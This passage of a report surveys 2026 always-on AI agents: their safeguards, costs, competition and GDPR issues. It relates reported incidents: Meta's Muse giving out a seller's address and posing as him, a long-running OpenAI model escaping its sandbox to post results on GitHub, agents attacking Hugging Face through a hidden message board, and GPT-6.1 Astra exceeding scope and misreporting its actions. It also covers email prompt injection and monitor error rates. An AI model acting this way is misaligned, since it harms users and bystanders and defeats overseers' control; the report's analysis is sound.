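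OpenAI hired Steinberger the same month. Sam Altman said Steinberger would work on the next generation of personal agents and that OpenAI expected them to become a core part of its products. OpenClaw remained open source. OpenAI also introduced workspace agents, which do recurring jobs for business customers. Google's always-on agent is Gemini Spark.

In September, Meta released Muse, a personal agent that runs on its own computer in the cloud. *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT* (Riley, 2026) dates the US release to 8 September. *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which relays reporting by the Guardian, gives 22 September and 3 million downloads. Meta may have announced Muse on the first date and opened it to everyone on the second. If so, it reached 3 million downloads within about a week, though downloads don't measure continued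 use.

OpenAI introduced its own agents, Dots, on 29 September at DevDay, its developer conference. Anthropic followed on 21 October with Claude Duet, available by waitlist to US subscribers on its Pro and Max plans. On 2 December, OpenAI extended Dots to the much larger group of ChatGPT Plus subscribers.

### How a Dot works

Each Dot has its own cloud computer and browser, so it can keep working when its owner's laptop is closed. It can connect to more than 4,000 apps through OpenAI's plugins and, with permission, work directly on the laptop. The owner can message or call it in ChatGPT, or reach it in Slack or Microsoft Teams, and it keeps the context across them. In October, OpenAI began letting some US subscribers text their Dots. A Dot can also start a text conversation, but only with its owner.

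When a Dot has no assigned task, it reads through the owner's connected apps looking for ways to help, which OpenAI calls proactive research. Its tools are read-only during this time, so it can't send a message or change a file. An action that could affect the owner's accounts or share information must first pass a separate check called auto-review. A monitoring system can also pause or stop a Dot if it detects a safety problem.

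An example in OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* shows how these rules work together. A Dot notices that a television its owner bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less. It can use read-only tools to find the receipt and look up the shop's price-match policy, but it has to ask the owner before starting a refund request. If the owner agrees, auto-review would presumably also apply, because the request involves the owner's account with the shop.

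The read-only rule prevents a Dot from doing something irreversible on a task nobody gave it, but it does not limit what the Dot learns. A Dot that searches an inbox for useful chores may remember what it reads. An attacker could also hide instructions in an email. The Dot could not act on them while it was only reading, but if it copied them into its notes, they could influence a later run in which it had permission to send messages.

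Purchases have the strictest rule. According to Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*, Plus and Pro subscribers in the United States can let a Dot pay through ChatGPT Wallet, but they must approve every purchase. A Dot can also fill in saved passwords if its owner allows it. For most other actions, owners decide what the Dot may do on its own, so protection can vary widely between users.

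Owners can watch a Dot's cloud computer as it works. The ChatGPT app lists what the Dot is doing, what it is monitoring and what it has finished, and the owner can remove tasks from the list. Thesis9's *Does ChatGPT Plus Have a Dot Now?* (2026) notes that users can pause a Dot at any time. All these controls depend on somebody remembering to use them. If an owner asks a Dot to watch an internet bill and then forgets, the Dot can go on reading the bills for years. A run limit would end the task after, say, 90 days unless the owner confirmed it. The app already lists monitoring tasks, so OpenAI could probably add an end date to each one fairly easily.

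For employers, OpenAI is also testing specialist agents, each with its own identity and credentials for a single job, such as processing invoices. Microsoft is working with OpenAI so that companies can manage these agents through Agent 365, Microsoft's system for controlling agents at work. A narrow job limits the damage an agent can do, but not how long it runs. A specialist agent might also be easier to forget than a personal Dot, because it could keep its credentials after the employee who set it up has left.

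### Four agents compared

Muse does much of the same work as Dots at a lower price. Meta said that most of what people do with Muse is free and that it sells subscriptions to heavier users. Keverenge suggests that someone who only wants an agent to watch eBay listings or flag missed emails can use Muse for free. Plus makes more sense for people who already work in ChatGPT, because a Dot can draw on what ChatGPT remembers about them. Having to brief another app is a switching cost that helps the $20 product compete with the free one.

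How Meta pays for Muse will affect the limits it sets on the agent. If Meta charged heavy users for subscriptions, it would have a reason to keep the free version's running time short. If it took a commission on the sales Muse arranges, it would have a reason to let Muse close deals with as few interruptions as possible.

Anthropic designed Duet for professionals and small-business owners. It sends a short briefing each morning, then watches the user's connected apps and writes only when something needs attention. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Duet* (2026), Duet checks with the user before acting on their behalf. Duet can act only if an automatic classifier also judges that the user wanted the action. A second classifier checks each message for leaks of sensitive information. Duet can use passwords without seeing them.

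| | OpenClaw | Muse | Dots | Claude Duet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What wakes it | Messages, scheduled jobs and a timer | Requests from the user, and things it is watching, such as listings or email | Messages, ongoing tasks and its own background research | Tasks from the user, a morning briefing and changes in connected apps |
| What it remembers | Notes in files on the owner's computer | Details the user supplies, and possibly details about the user's contacts | The owner's preferences, and what ChatGPT remembers about the owner | The user's existing Claude memory |
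| What needs approval | Whatever the owner decides | Depends on the user's permission settings | Every purchase, and other actions as the owner chooses | Actions on the user's behalf, with Claude judging when to ask |
| Expiry or renewal | None | None known | None known; the owner can pause it | None known |
| Who pays | The owner pays for the model; the software is free | Mostly free; heavier users subscribe | Subscribers, from $20 a month | Pro and Max subscribers, within their normal usage limits |

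None of the four is known to expire by default. OpenClaw is designed to run on the owner's machine until the owner stops it. The companies behind the other three could have unadvertised time limits, such as closing an agent that nobody has contacted for a year. But a limit that users don't know about would not prompt them to consider whether they still want the agent.

Usage allowances are the closest thing to a run limit on the commercial agents. Duet draws on the same allowance as the rest of Claude, so a user who gives it a lot of work has less left for chatting. Running out of allowance can interrupt an agent, but it can resume when the allowance refills, without anyone having to decide whether it should.

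The companies do restrict individual actions. Every agent in the table can ask for permission before doing something important, and the two newest also have automatic checks. A purchase that needs approval today will also need it in three years, which is an advantage over a one-off renewal. However, both safeguards assess each action as it comes up, so they might miss an agent whose hundreds of permitted actions add up to something the owner never intended, or one whose memories have gradually become wrong.

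### Whether each release answered a rival

In several headlines, journalists presented these releases as replies to rival products. *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) and TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026) set Dots against Muse, and *Claude Duet is Anthropic's answer to Meta Muse and OpenAI Dots* (Bonifacic, 2026) set Duet against both. The companies' statements suggest that the plans were older than these headlines imply.

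The best evidence for this comes from OpenAI in 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent, which worked only on tasks a user had started. In Sequoia Capital's interview with the team that built it, *OpenAI Just Released ChatGPT Agent, Its Most Powerful Agent Yet*, one member said that memory would be very important for agents, and that in future an agent should also do things "without you having to even ask in the first place". That fairly describes a Dot, and it was said more than a year before Meta released Muse. Altman's statement about hiring Steinberger also came before Muse, by seven months.

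The dates also suggest that OpenAI was developing Dots before Muse came out. Dots appeared three weeks after the earlier of Muse's two reported release dates, which is too little time to build a service with a separate cloud computer for every user. OpenAI's staff and at least one outside tester were already using Dots. OpenAI would also have chosen the date of its conference well in advance.

OpenClaw may have had more influence than Muse. Within a few weeks, it showed that people would give an agent access to their email and calendars despite the obvious risks, and OpenAI hired its creator within a month of its sudden success. But OpenAI had wanted to build this kind of product before OpenClaw existed, so OpenClaw probably made the project a higher priority rather than giving OpenAI the idea.

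It is harder to tell whether Anthropic built Duet in response to Muse and Dots. It reused parts from its existing products, including the classifier that approves actions in Claude Code, its coding agent, so it could have built Duet quickly after seeing the other two. It could also have been developing Duet all along. Anthropic opened a waitlist three weeks after Dots, for US subscribers only. It may have wanted to show that it had a comparable product before the product was ready for everyone, but companies also normally test risky products on a small group first.

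Competition had a more visible effect on who could get these agents. The cheapest personal plan with a Dot cost $100 a month in September and $20 by December. In December, OpenAI also made Dots available in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, where it had initially withheld them from Pro subscribers. OpenAI had good reason to hurry because it had a free rival, but it might have done all of this anyway. It has often released features to its most expensive plans first, as it did with ChatGPT's memory of past chats.

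The default also changed for large organisations. In September, Dots on ChatGPT Enterprise were a beta feature that was off by default, but since December they have been on by default. This counts against the expectation that limits last longest in business products. Anthropic did the opposite with Claude's memory, making it stricter for businesses. The end of the beta test could explain the change, and administrators can still change the setting, but organisations that never examine it will now have always-on agents.

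OpenAI was evidently still willing to delay a model over safety concerns. Less than a day before launching Dots, an always-on agent built on the existing GPT-6 Astra model, it delayed that model's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra.

### Cheaper runs and fewer questions

Always-on agents were hard to sell for $20 a month when each run was expensive, but the price of long tasks has since fallen quickly. Anthropic reports that solving a task on one long-horizon coding benchmark costs 78% less with Claude Opus 5.5, the model behind Duet, than with Opus 5. The same budget pays for about four and a half times as many solved tasks.

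An agent that watches for changes also costs money each time it wakes. If it wakes every 30 minutes, it runs 1,440 checks in a 30-day month. At one cent each, the checks would cost $14.40, leaving little of a $20 subscription for other work. If that cost fell by 78% too, the checks would come to $3.17. These prices are hypothetical, and savings on hard coding problems may not carry over to short checks of an inbox. But a large enough drop in computing costs could turn a product that loses money into one a company can include in an ordinary plan.

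Companies can also reduce the number of checks. In September, OpenAI began letting a change in a connected app start an automation in ChatGPT. The model then doesn't have to run a check every half hour that usually finds nothing, so the agent responds faster and costs less to run.

In April 2026, Anthropic stopped letting people use their flat-price Claude subscriptions to run OpenClaw and similar outside tools, because these used far more computation than ordinary chatting and were costly to serve. Customers who wanted to keep running them had to pay by use. This fits the prediction that sellers will restrict agents on flat-price plans and welcome them where customers pay by use. Six months later, Anthropic included Duet in the same kind of subscription, so subscribers could have an always-on agent for a flat price, within their usage allowance, as long as the agent was Anthropic's.

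OpenAI has been even more generous. For the first month, it did not count Dots' activity against subscribers' usage allowances. Enterprise customers can use Dots at no extra charge until 13 January 2027, according to らぼまる's Japanese news report *Dots、ChatGPT Plusで世界中で利用可能に EEA・UK・スイスにも* (2026). In late October, OpenAI also doubled the allowance for long-running work and coding on two of its Pro plans. Some of this is promotion, and OpenAI may be losing money to attract users. Either way, it is loosening a limit that existed to save computation, as one would expect if nobody had adopted that limit for safety.

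On the supply side, models have also become better at deciding when to ask for permission. An agent that asks before every step saves its owner little time, and people soon stop reading the requests. In March 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts. This was one of its reasons for building the classifier that Duet now uses, which allows routine actions and blocks those that seem to go beyond what the user wanted.

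The classifier makes mistakes too. Anthropic tested an early version on a small set of real actions in which Claude had overreached, and it missed 17% of them. It was a better safeguard than a user who approves everything, but worse than a careful user.

Small error rates also matter more for agents that never stop. An agent that makes 20 decisions a day about whether to ask its owner, and gets 99% of them right, will still make about six mistakes a month. Most would be trivial, such as accepting a meeting at an awkward time. But the owner is often not watching when a mistake happens, and may find out only from somebody else.

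### Muse gives out a home address

Matt Robb, who reviews consumer technology, let Muse handle his Facebook Marketplace listings, including one for a keyboard. According to Bot Mutiny, a buyer named Usman asked one Saturday whether the keyboard was still available and got an immediate answer, "Yep still available!" They agreed on a price, and Muse sent Usman an address in Toronto.

Usman arrived several hours later with his wife and daughter and messaged that he was outside. Muse replied, "yep I'm here!" Robb was not there and did not know that anyone was coming. Usman waited for 20 minutes and left. An hour later he got an apology, apparently from Robb, for being "tied up". The first message Robb wrote himself reached Usman a day later and explained that an AI had been running the account.

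Robb told the Guardian that he had entered his address as the pickup location but had never allowed Muse to give it to buyers. He also said that Muse had accepted low offers without asking him. *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* (Sood, 2026) reported that Meta was investigating and that it was unclear whether Muse had exceeded its permissions or acted within them. An Indonesian report, *Muse AI Meta Bagikan Alamat Rumah Pengguna, Ini yang Terjadi* (Jumali, 2026), traced the problem to a misinterpreted permission setting. Muse later wrote, "I never asked for consent," but a model's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence of what went wrong.

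If the cause was a permission setting, Robb and Meta understood that setting differently. A person who enters a pickup address on a sales site could easily expect the software to give it to a buyer at some point, but could just as easily expect to be asked first and told that a stranger was on the way.

A rule requiring Muse to ask before sharing an address would have prevented the incident, as would a rule against pretending to be the owner. A run limit would not have helped, because everything happened within a few hours of a task that Robb had only recently assigned, nor would a retention limit, because Muse needed the address to do its job. Dots are read-only during background research, but that would not have protected Robb, who had asked his agent to sell things. A Dot would have relied on auto-review to stop the message.

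The buyer, Usman, had even less control than Robb because he was not using Muse and so had no settings to change. He thought he was talking to a person, and he and his family waited outside because he had been falsely told that the seller was at home. Recall raised the same problem, since it could save what other people had written without asking them. *Meta Muse AI agent raises privacy fears for non-users* (Krištopaitytė, 2026) extends the concern to Muse's memory, which may include details about users' friends, relatives and contacts. Meta's apps have about 3.9 billion users, so a very large number of people could appear in the memory of someone else's agent.

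In October, *Meta's Muse AI Agent Caught Leaking Users' Intimate Personal Information* (Wilkins, 2026) reported that Muse was exposing sensitive chat logs to the public, and that finding them took no hacking skill. A retention limit would have reduced the exposure, because Meta could not have leaked logs it had already deleted.

These reports do not show that Muse is more dangerous than Dots or Duet. Muse was free and had millions of downloads, so it had more chances to go wrong in public, while Duet still had a waitlist. The incident with the address also attracted attention partly because it happened to a technology reviewer. Sataua (2026) was still covering it three weeks later in *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man’s house*. Despite the attention, OpenAI introduced Dots the day after Sood's report, and Anthropic opened the waitlist for Duet two days after Sataua's.

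### Amazon keeps shopping agents out

Websites can limit agents, as can the companies that make them. In 2025 Amazon, the largest online retailer in the United States, tried to keep out agents from several AI companies, including Google and OpenAI. It did this by changing the file that tells automated visitors which pages they may open, but agents can ignore the file because it is only a request.

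In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser has an assistant that can log in to a customer's Amazon account and buy things. Amazon said that Perplexity had disguised the assistant as an ordinary Chrome browser and had continued after being told to stop. Perplexity argued that its assistant acts for the customer, with permission, and so has the same rights on the site as the customer. It also accused Amazon of wanting people to keep looking at advertisements.

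In March 2026, a federal judge in California sided with Amazon early in the case and ordered Perplexity to keep Comet out of customers' Amazon accounts. Customers had given Comet permission to use their accounts, but Amazon had not, and the judge thought Amazon was likely to succeed in arguing that Comet needed permission from both. An appeals court paused the order later that month.

If courts accept this argument, websites will have considerable power over always-on agents. A Dot that has its owner's password and approval for a purchase could still be legally trespassing if the shop objects. No AI company could gain an advantage by ignoring the rule, since the shop could enforce it against all of them. If the competitive argument is right, limits of this kind will last, because they do not depend on companies restraining themselves while they lose customers to one another.

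But Amazon's rule does not restrict what an agent remembers or how long it runs. An agent that Amazon blocks can keep monitoring prices elsewhere indefinitely. Amazon's motives are partly commercial. It earned about $56 billion from advertising in 2024, and an agent that goes straight to the cheapest suitable product bypasses sponsored listings. Amazon also has its own shopping assistant and a feature called Buy for Me, which buys goods for customers from other companies' websites.

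Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors in October 2025 that the company was talking to the makers of outside agents and expected to work with some of them over time. Amazon may therefore let only approved agents shop on its site, under a paid arrangement. It could require those agents to identify themselves and to get the customer's approval for each order, but it would have little reason to care whether they ever expire.

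## ChatGPT Pulse and Codex's Persistent mode: one product withdrawn and one held back

In the year it launched Dots, OpenAI also retired ChatGPT Pulse, a daily briefing that ChatGPT prepared overnight, and left an always-on mode for Codex, its coding agent, switched off. It also withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that persisted longer at tasks than the previous one but was worse at staying within what users had authorised.

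A company might withdraw a product or hold it back because few people want it, it costs too much to run, it doesn't work well enough yet, or it is unsafe. Only a decision made for safety would show that a company will give up persistence its customers want.

### A briefing that ChatGPT wrote overnight

Pulse came out on 25 September 2025 for mobile users on the Pro plan, according to AI CERTS's *ChatGPT Pulse Sunset*. Each night, ChatGPT looked through a user's past chats and memories for subjects to research, and in the morning it showed the results on five to ten cards. In an example from OpenAI's *ChatGPT Pulse*, someone who has asked about a city garden and loves tomatoes wakes up to advice on the best variety for the space. Pulse worked only if both of ChatGPT's memory settings were on, and it could read Gmail and Google Calendar if the user allowed it.

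ChatGPT deleted each Pulse briefing after a day unless the user saved it or replied to it. This limit didn't apply to the chats and memories used to produce the briefing.

The essay *Fix the Code, Set Its Own Alarm, Watch CI* dates Pulse's retirement to 17 June 2026, almost nine months after the launch. OpenAI gave Pro users 14 days' notice, so that date could be the day of the announcement or the last day of access.

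OpenAI said it had learned from Pulse that proactive features work best when they are "personalized, action-oriented, and steerable by the user". It also said that people made heavy use of tasks, which are jobs they set for ChatGPT themselves, once it added these to Pulse. The essay argues more bluntly that Pulse kept bringing up matters users had settled weeks earlier, misjudged when to interrupt, and gave people something to read when they wanted something done. OpenAI has not given these reasons, but the first is consistent with the problem of stale memories, which it released Dreaming to fix in the same month.

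Scheduled tasks can still do most of what Pulse did. A user can ask ChatGPT for a daily digest of useful ideas from past chats and emails, covering things like bills, travel and appointments. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *What has ChatGPT Pulse done to help you?*, a user shared a longer prompt from Justin Bleuel of the ChatGPT team. The prompt tells ChatGPT to review recent chats, saved memories and any connected Gmail or calendar at 8 each morning, and pick four to six items. Scheduled tasks are open to all ChatGPT users, so this kind of briefing is now available to many more people than it was through Pulse, which was still limited to Pro subscribers when it closed.

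The default became stricter. Pulse apparently ran for any Pro user who had memory on and hadn't turned Pulse off, while a scheduled briefing runs only if a user asks for it.

OpenAI most likely withdrew Pulse because too few people wanted the format or because the product wasn't good enough. It released no usage figures that would separate the two explanations. Altman had called Pulse his favourite feature, as he had once called memory, so his enthusiasm is a poor guide to what customers want. Cost may have contributed, because ChatGPT researched a briefing every night even for people who never opened it. But OpenAI didn't mention cost, and nothing in its explanation suggests a safety problem.

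OpenAI had a replacement ready when it closed Pulse, so the retirement did not create any period of restraint. By 29 September, 15 weeks after the reported retirement date, OpenAI was selling Dots, which do similar background research across far more apps.

### An agent that sets its own alarm

Codex writes and tests software. In its normal modes it stops after minutes or hours, even if the task is unfinished, and Gizmodo's *Nevertheless, OpenAI Persists With New Always-On Agent* notes that users complain about this. On 27 August 2026, Wired reported that OpenAI's public code for Codex contained an unreleased Persistent mode, labelled "Continue working until put to sleep" in the menu.

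*Codex CLI's Persistent Mode* (Vaughan, 2026) describes two features that go with Persistent mode. Proactivity has the agent give itself follow-up tasks after it finishes the original one. The other feature lets the agent message the user without being asked, which it should do "sparingly".

*Fix the Code, Set Its Own Alarm, Watch CI* uses OpenAI's written instructions to the agent to work out how a session might go. A user asks Codex to fix a software test that fails intermittently. Codex changes the code, then has to wait while a server runs the project's automatic checks.

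1. Before going to sleep, Codex writes a checkpoint with four items: the goal (the repair passes the checks), the status (the checks have started), the completion criteria (every check passes) and the time of its next look (in two minutes).
2. It wakes, reads the checkpoint and finds the checks still running. It goes back to sleep without messaging the user.
3. On a later look, one check has failed. Codex reads the logs, finds that a network fault caused the failure, records this and postpones its next look.
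4. When everything passes, Codex tells the user. It has spotted two similar faults in the same file, but it asks before touching them because the user authorised only one repair.

This is an illustration, not a record of a real run, but it shows how much the agent would decide for itself. The essay compares background agents by who decides when they run and who keeps their task list. The same comparison applies to Pulse.

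| | Who decides when it runs | Who decides what it works on |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled tasks and Codex Automations | The user | The user |
| Codex's goal command | The agent, until it reaches the goal | The user |
| Pulse | OpenAI, which ran it every night | ChatGPT, with suggestions from the user |
| Persistent mode | The agent | The user at first, then the agent |

Under the instructions, persistence "does not broaden" the scope of what the agent is authorised to do. An agent that has run all night may do no more than it could at the start, and it must ask before changing anything outside that scope. According to Vaughan, the user's approval settings still apply, as does the sandbox, an environment that restricts which files and networks the agent can reach.

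The rule restricts what the agent does, not how long it runs. If a user asks Codex to keep watching something, its instructions don't allow it to decide on its own to stop.

### Why Persistent mode stayed off

An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed that the company was testing Persistent mode but had "no immediate plans to launch it". The public code marked the mode as disabled in requests to OpenAI's servers, so users could not run it. OpenAI does not appear to have released the mode by early December 2026 and has not said why.

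Weak demand is unlikely to be why OpenAI held back Persistent mode, given the complaints about Codex stopping early. OpenAI also had a competitive reason to release it quickly. Gizmodo described the company as starting to fall behind on always-on agents, since Microsoft had announced one and Meta was reportedly building another.

Cost is a more plausible explanation. The instructions tell Codex to wake every one to three minutes while work is active, or 480 to 1,440 times a day. At a hypothetical one cent per check, that would cost $144 to $432 a month. The real figure would be lower, because the agent is supposed to wait longer when little is happening and to use existing notifications where it can. But the agent decides how often to wake, so neither OpenAI nor the customer can predict the bill. OpenAI put the mode in the menu where users choose how much reasoning the model does, which suggests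 that it sees persistence as a way of using computation. OpenAI's *Codex-maxxing for long-running work*, a guide that encourages people to keep important threads going, warns that these may cost more to run than new ones.

The mode was also unfinished. The stable version of Codex in late August had no system for putting an agent to sleep and waking it, and only partial controls on its budget. Unprompted work requires good judgement about when to step in, which models may lack. *Fix the Code* cites ProAgentBench, a test built from more than 28,000 real events, on which the best model judged correctly whether to offer help 64.4% of the time. If half the events called for help, guessing would score 50%. The benchmark is closer to an agent choosing its own follow-up work than to waiting for a software check, which is easier because the agent can look at the result.

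The evidence that OpenAI held Persistent mode back for safety reasons is circumstantial. The company had just published an account of a serious incident in which its agents would not give up, so launching the mode that week would have looked careless. But OpenAI was adding the mode's instructions to its code at about the same time.

OpenAI has left the mode off for just over three months since Wired's report, which is not unusual for a feature in testing. It released Dots 33 days after the report, so it was not avoiding always-on agents in general.

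### Agents that would not give up

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described what went wrong when its staff used a model built to work alone for very long periods. The model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known claim in geometry. Earlier models would stop and report back when they met a restriction, but this one often looked for a way around it.

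In one test, OpenAI told the model to share its results only on the company's internal Slack, but the public benchmark it was working on included instructions to post them on GitHub. The model spent about an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, then posted the results on GitHub. Earlier models had given up on that part of the task.

This exposes a gap in the rule that persistence does not broaden an agent's scope. The model's permissions were no broader after an hour than at the start, but the extra time let it do something they did not allow. OpenAI also found that its models became worse at remembering instructions over long runs, which is a problem for any safeguard that is an instruction.

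OpenAI paused internal use of the model, built new tests from the failures and trained the model to remember instructions for longer. It also added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions, to catch problems that checks on single actions miss. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who decides whether the work should continue. This resembles a run limit, except that the user makes that decision after suspicious behaviour rather than after a fixed time.

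OpenAI then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. The evidence is encouraging but limited, since OpenAI chose the cases and graded the results, and a model does not always act the same way when a situation is replayed. OpenAI had restored limited access several weeks before it published the report on 20 July, and had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards in that time.

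A second report, in August, covered an attack that OpenAI's agents carried out during an evaluation against Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Reece (2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that the agents rarely "gave up", even on tasks that looked impossible. As they used more reasoning effort, some tried increasingly risky strategies. The agents also seemed to influence one another through a secret message board. OpenAI listed persistence on seemingly impossible tasks as one of four patterns behind the incident, so it is unclear how much of the harm would have occurred without that persistence.

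These incidents support run limits better than the theoretical arguments about an agent's planning horizon do. If OpenAI had stopped its model after 30 minutes, the model would probably not have got out of the sandbox. A 90-day renewal rule would have made no difference. But a 30-minute limit would also have prevented the long, difficult work OpenAI built the model to do, which helps explain why the company chose monitoring.

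### The decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that people expected a major improvement, especially on tasks done without human help. OpenAI held the model back on 28 September, the day before it introduced Dots.

According to Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain, said the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations. One tested whether it stayed within its authorised scope, and the other whether it reported its actions truthfully. TechSpot reported that Jain also said the model was more persistent at completing tasks and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised actions. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive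 behavior* (Moon, 2026) cites a New York Times report that the model fell short of safety standards.

Safety is the best-supported explanation for OpenAI's decision to withhold the model. OpenAI gave it as the reason and named the evaluations, and there is no sign that customers didn't want the model or that it was too expensive to run. But OpenAI also had a commercial reason to withhold it, because customers, particularly businesses, would be poorly served by an agent that exceeds its instructions and then misreports what it did. This makes safety hard to separate from product quality. A stronger test of whether safety was the cause would be a model that customers liked and that mainly endangered other people.

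OpenAI also lost fairly little by waiting. It had released GPT-6 Astra only 25 days earlier, and its president, Greg Brockman, had called the model a "generational leap", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-6 Astra was significantly less likely than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol to take unauthorised or destructive actions, so it was a reasonable choice for Dots. OpenAI did give something up, because an always-on agent would benefit more than most products from a model that works better alone. But OpenAI did not limit how long Dots run or what they remember.

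OpenAI's restraint lasted about seven weeks. A smaller related model, GPT-6.1 Terra, reached Codex and ChatGPT Work on 26 October, according to OpenAI's release notes. GPT-6.2 Astra followed in mid-November, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2* covers its use in the same two products. Customers waited roughly two to six weeks longer for a new top model than originally planned. Results for GPT-6.2 Astra on the two evaluations that its predecessor failed would help show whether OpenAI had fixed the problem or accepted more of the risk. Seven weeks is too short to show whether OpenAI would hold back a model while customers left for a rival's.

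## European data protection law and the retention of chats

OpenAI chose to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra and could have reversed that decision at any time, but a company cannot set aside a law as easily. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, binds every company that offers services to people in the EU, so a company that obeys it does not lose users there to rivals that are legally exempt. The GDPR also applies in Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, which form the European Economic Area (EEA) with the EU. The United Kingdom kept a close copy after leaving the EU, and Switzerland has a similar law.

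The GDPR sets general principles but no maximum number of days for keeping a chat. Each company decides how to apply those principles unless a user or regulator challenges its decision.

### One illness, a year later

Suppose a woman in Spain told ChatGPT a year ago that she was taking tablets for depression and asked whether they could be making her tired. The chat is still in her history, and ChatGPT has added her depression to its profile of her. Today she asks for help with a job application. Such a memory would not be unusual. In Dash and colleagues' study of saved notes, 54% of participants had at least one entry in the categories that European law specially protects, most often health.

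The principle of purpose limitation allows a company to collect personal data only for specified purposes and bars it from reusing the data in ways incompatible with them. Answering a user's question about tablets for an illness is one purpose, and using that chat to improve the user's job application is another. But OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026) lists personalising a user's experience as a purpose in its own right. If regulators accept a purpose that broad, it covers almost any later use of the illness in an answer. For advertising, however, OpenAI asks European users for consent before using their past chats to personalise ads.

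Data minimisation requires a company to hold only the personal data it needs for its purpose. ChatGPT does not need to know that a user has depression to improve her cover letter, and experiments have shown that irrelevant memories can distort a model's advice. A stricter design would leave the depression out of her profile and search the old chat about her tablets only if she asked about them again. OpenAI could reply that nobody knows in advance which facts will prove useful, but that argument would justify keeping nearly everything a person tells an assistant.

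Under the storage limitation principle, a company may keep data in identifiable form only as long as the purpose requires. If the woman finished her treatment in the spring, the line in her profile is out of date even for health questions. If she still takes the tablets, OpenAI can argue that it needs the line for as long as she has an account. In practice, it keeps chats and memories until the user deletes them, then removes them within 30 days. Its policy lists sensitivity as one factor in deciding how long to keep data, but the same until-deleted rule applies to a diagnosis and a favourite pasta dish.

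Health data need a special justification, such as explicit consent, in addition to an ordinary legal basis. OpenAI bases personalisation on its contract with the user and on its legitimate interests, but neither meets the extra requirement for health data. The woman chose to mention her depression when she asked about tablets, but that is not obviously explicit consent to a lasting note about her depression.

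She has a right to have the information erased, particularly once OpenAI no longer needs it. She has to remove it in several places, as with any fact in ChatGPT's memory. OpenAI may also keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days for safety and debugging. Deleting the original chat would not remove a copy that OpenAI had already separated from her account to improve its models, if she had allowed that use.

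The right to portability lets a user take data to another company in a machine-readable form. It covers only data that the user provided and that the company processes on the basis of consent or a contract. The user's own messages should qualify, but a profile the company builds from them may not, because regulators exclude inferred information and OpenAI relies partly on a different legal basis, legitimate interests. The import tools from Anthropic and Google do not depend on this right. The separate right of access is broader, and participants in the Dash study used it to get their records.

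These rules give the woman considerable power if she acts, but otherwise the company can keep her illness in the profile for as long as it judges "necessary".

### A different default in Europe

The GDPR also requires companies, by default, to process only the data that each purpose requires. This rule covers how long a company stores data as well as how much it collects. It is probably the clearest legal reason to leave a memory feature off until the user turns it on.

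When OpenAI introduced memory based on past chats on 10 April 2025, it left out the EEA, the UK and Switzerland, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI brings longer-term memory feature to free ChatGPT users* (2025). Paying users there got the feature four weeks later, but it was off by default. Elsewhere, it turned on automatically for paying users who had memory enabled.

OpenAI again treated Europe differently when it gave free users a lighter version of the memory upgrade on 3 June. Outside Europe, anyone with memory enabled was upgraded automatically. European users had to accept a prompt or turn the upgrade on in settings. The law had not kept the feature off the European market, since users there could get it the same day as everyone else.

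Two later products, Computer History and Dots, also reached Europe after a delay. OpenAI published the earlier dates in its release notes, and Releasebot's *ChatGPT Updates & Release Notes* (2026) reproduces the December note on Dots.

| Feature | Release elsewhere | Release in the EEA, UK and Switzerland | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory of past chats, paid plans | 10 April 2025 | 8 May 2025 | Off in Europe; on elsewhere if memory was enabled |
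| Memory of recent chats, free plan | 3 June 2025 | 3 June 2025 | A prompt in Europe; on elsewhere if memory was enabled |
| Computer History, Pro plan | 13 August 2026 | 20 August 2026 | Off everywhere |
| Dots, Pro plan | 29 September 2026 | 2 December 2026 | The user has to set one up everywhere |

The delays ranged from zero to about nine weeks. They may have given OpenAI time to check its legal position, but none became permanent.

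OpenAI's announcements did not explain the different memory default, so the role of the GDPR is an inference, though a reasonable one. The different default applied in the countries with this kind of law, and OpenAI had little commercial reason to make it harder for users there to switch on a feature it was promoting. It also applied in the UK and Switzerland, which are outside the EU, so OpenAI seems to have used one setting for a group of similar legal systems instead of working out the minimum each required.

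The difference probably mattered to many users, since defaults strongly affect consent in experiments. But a prompt is more noticeable than a setting buried in a menu, and a well-designed one could persuade most people to agree. Measuring the effect would require regional figures on how many did.

It is unclear whether the difference still holds for the 2026 system, which builds a profile in the background. OpenAI released it to paying US users on 4 June and said other countries would follow over the next few weeks. In that month's release notes, OpenAI promised to notify users when the update reached them, which is not the same as asking for their consent. The help page on memory says features vary by region but does not state the default setting for Europe. The August privacy policy relies on consent for personalised ads but not for personalisation generally, so OpenAI may believe it can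 turn on the new memory without asking.

American health privacy law has a similar effect on one group of customers. In ChatGPT for Healthcare, and in Enterprise workspaces set up for regulated data, the newer memory system is off by default. OpenAI tells these customers not to enter protected health information while using it, because its agreement with them under that law does not cover the feature. The default is therefore stricter for a hospital than for a US consumer who types the same diagnosis into an ordinary account.

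### The Italian fine and its annulment

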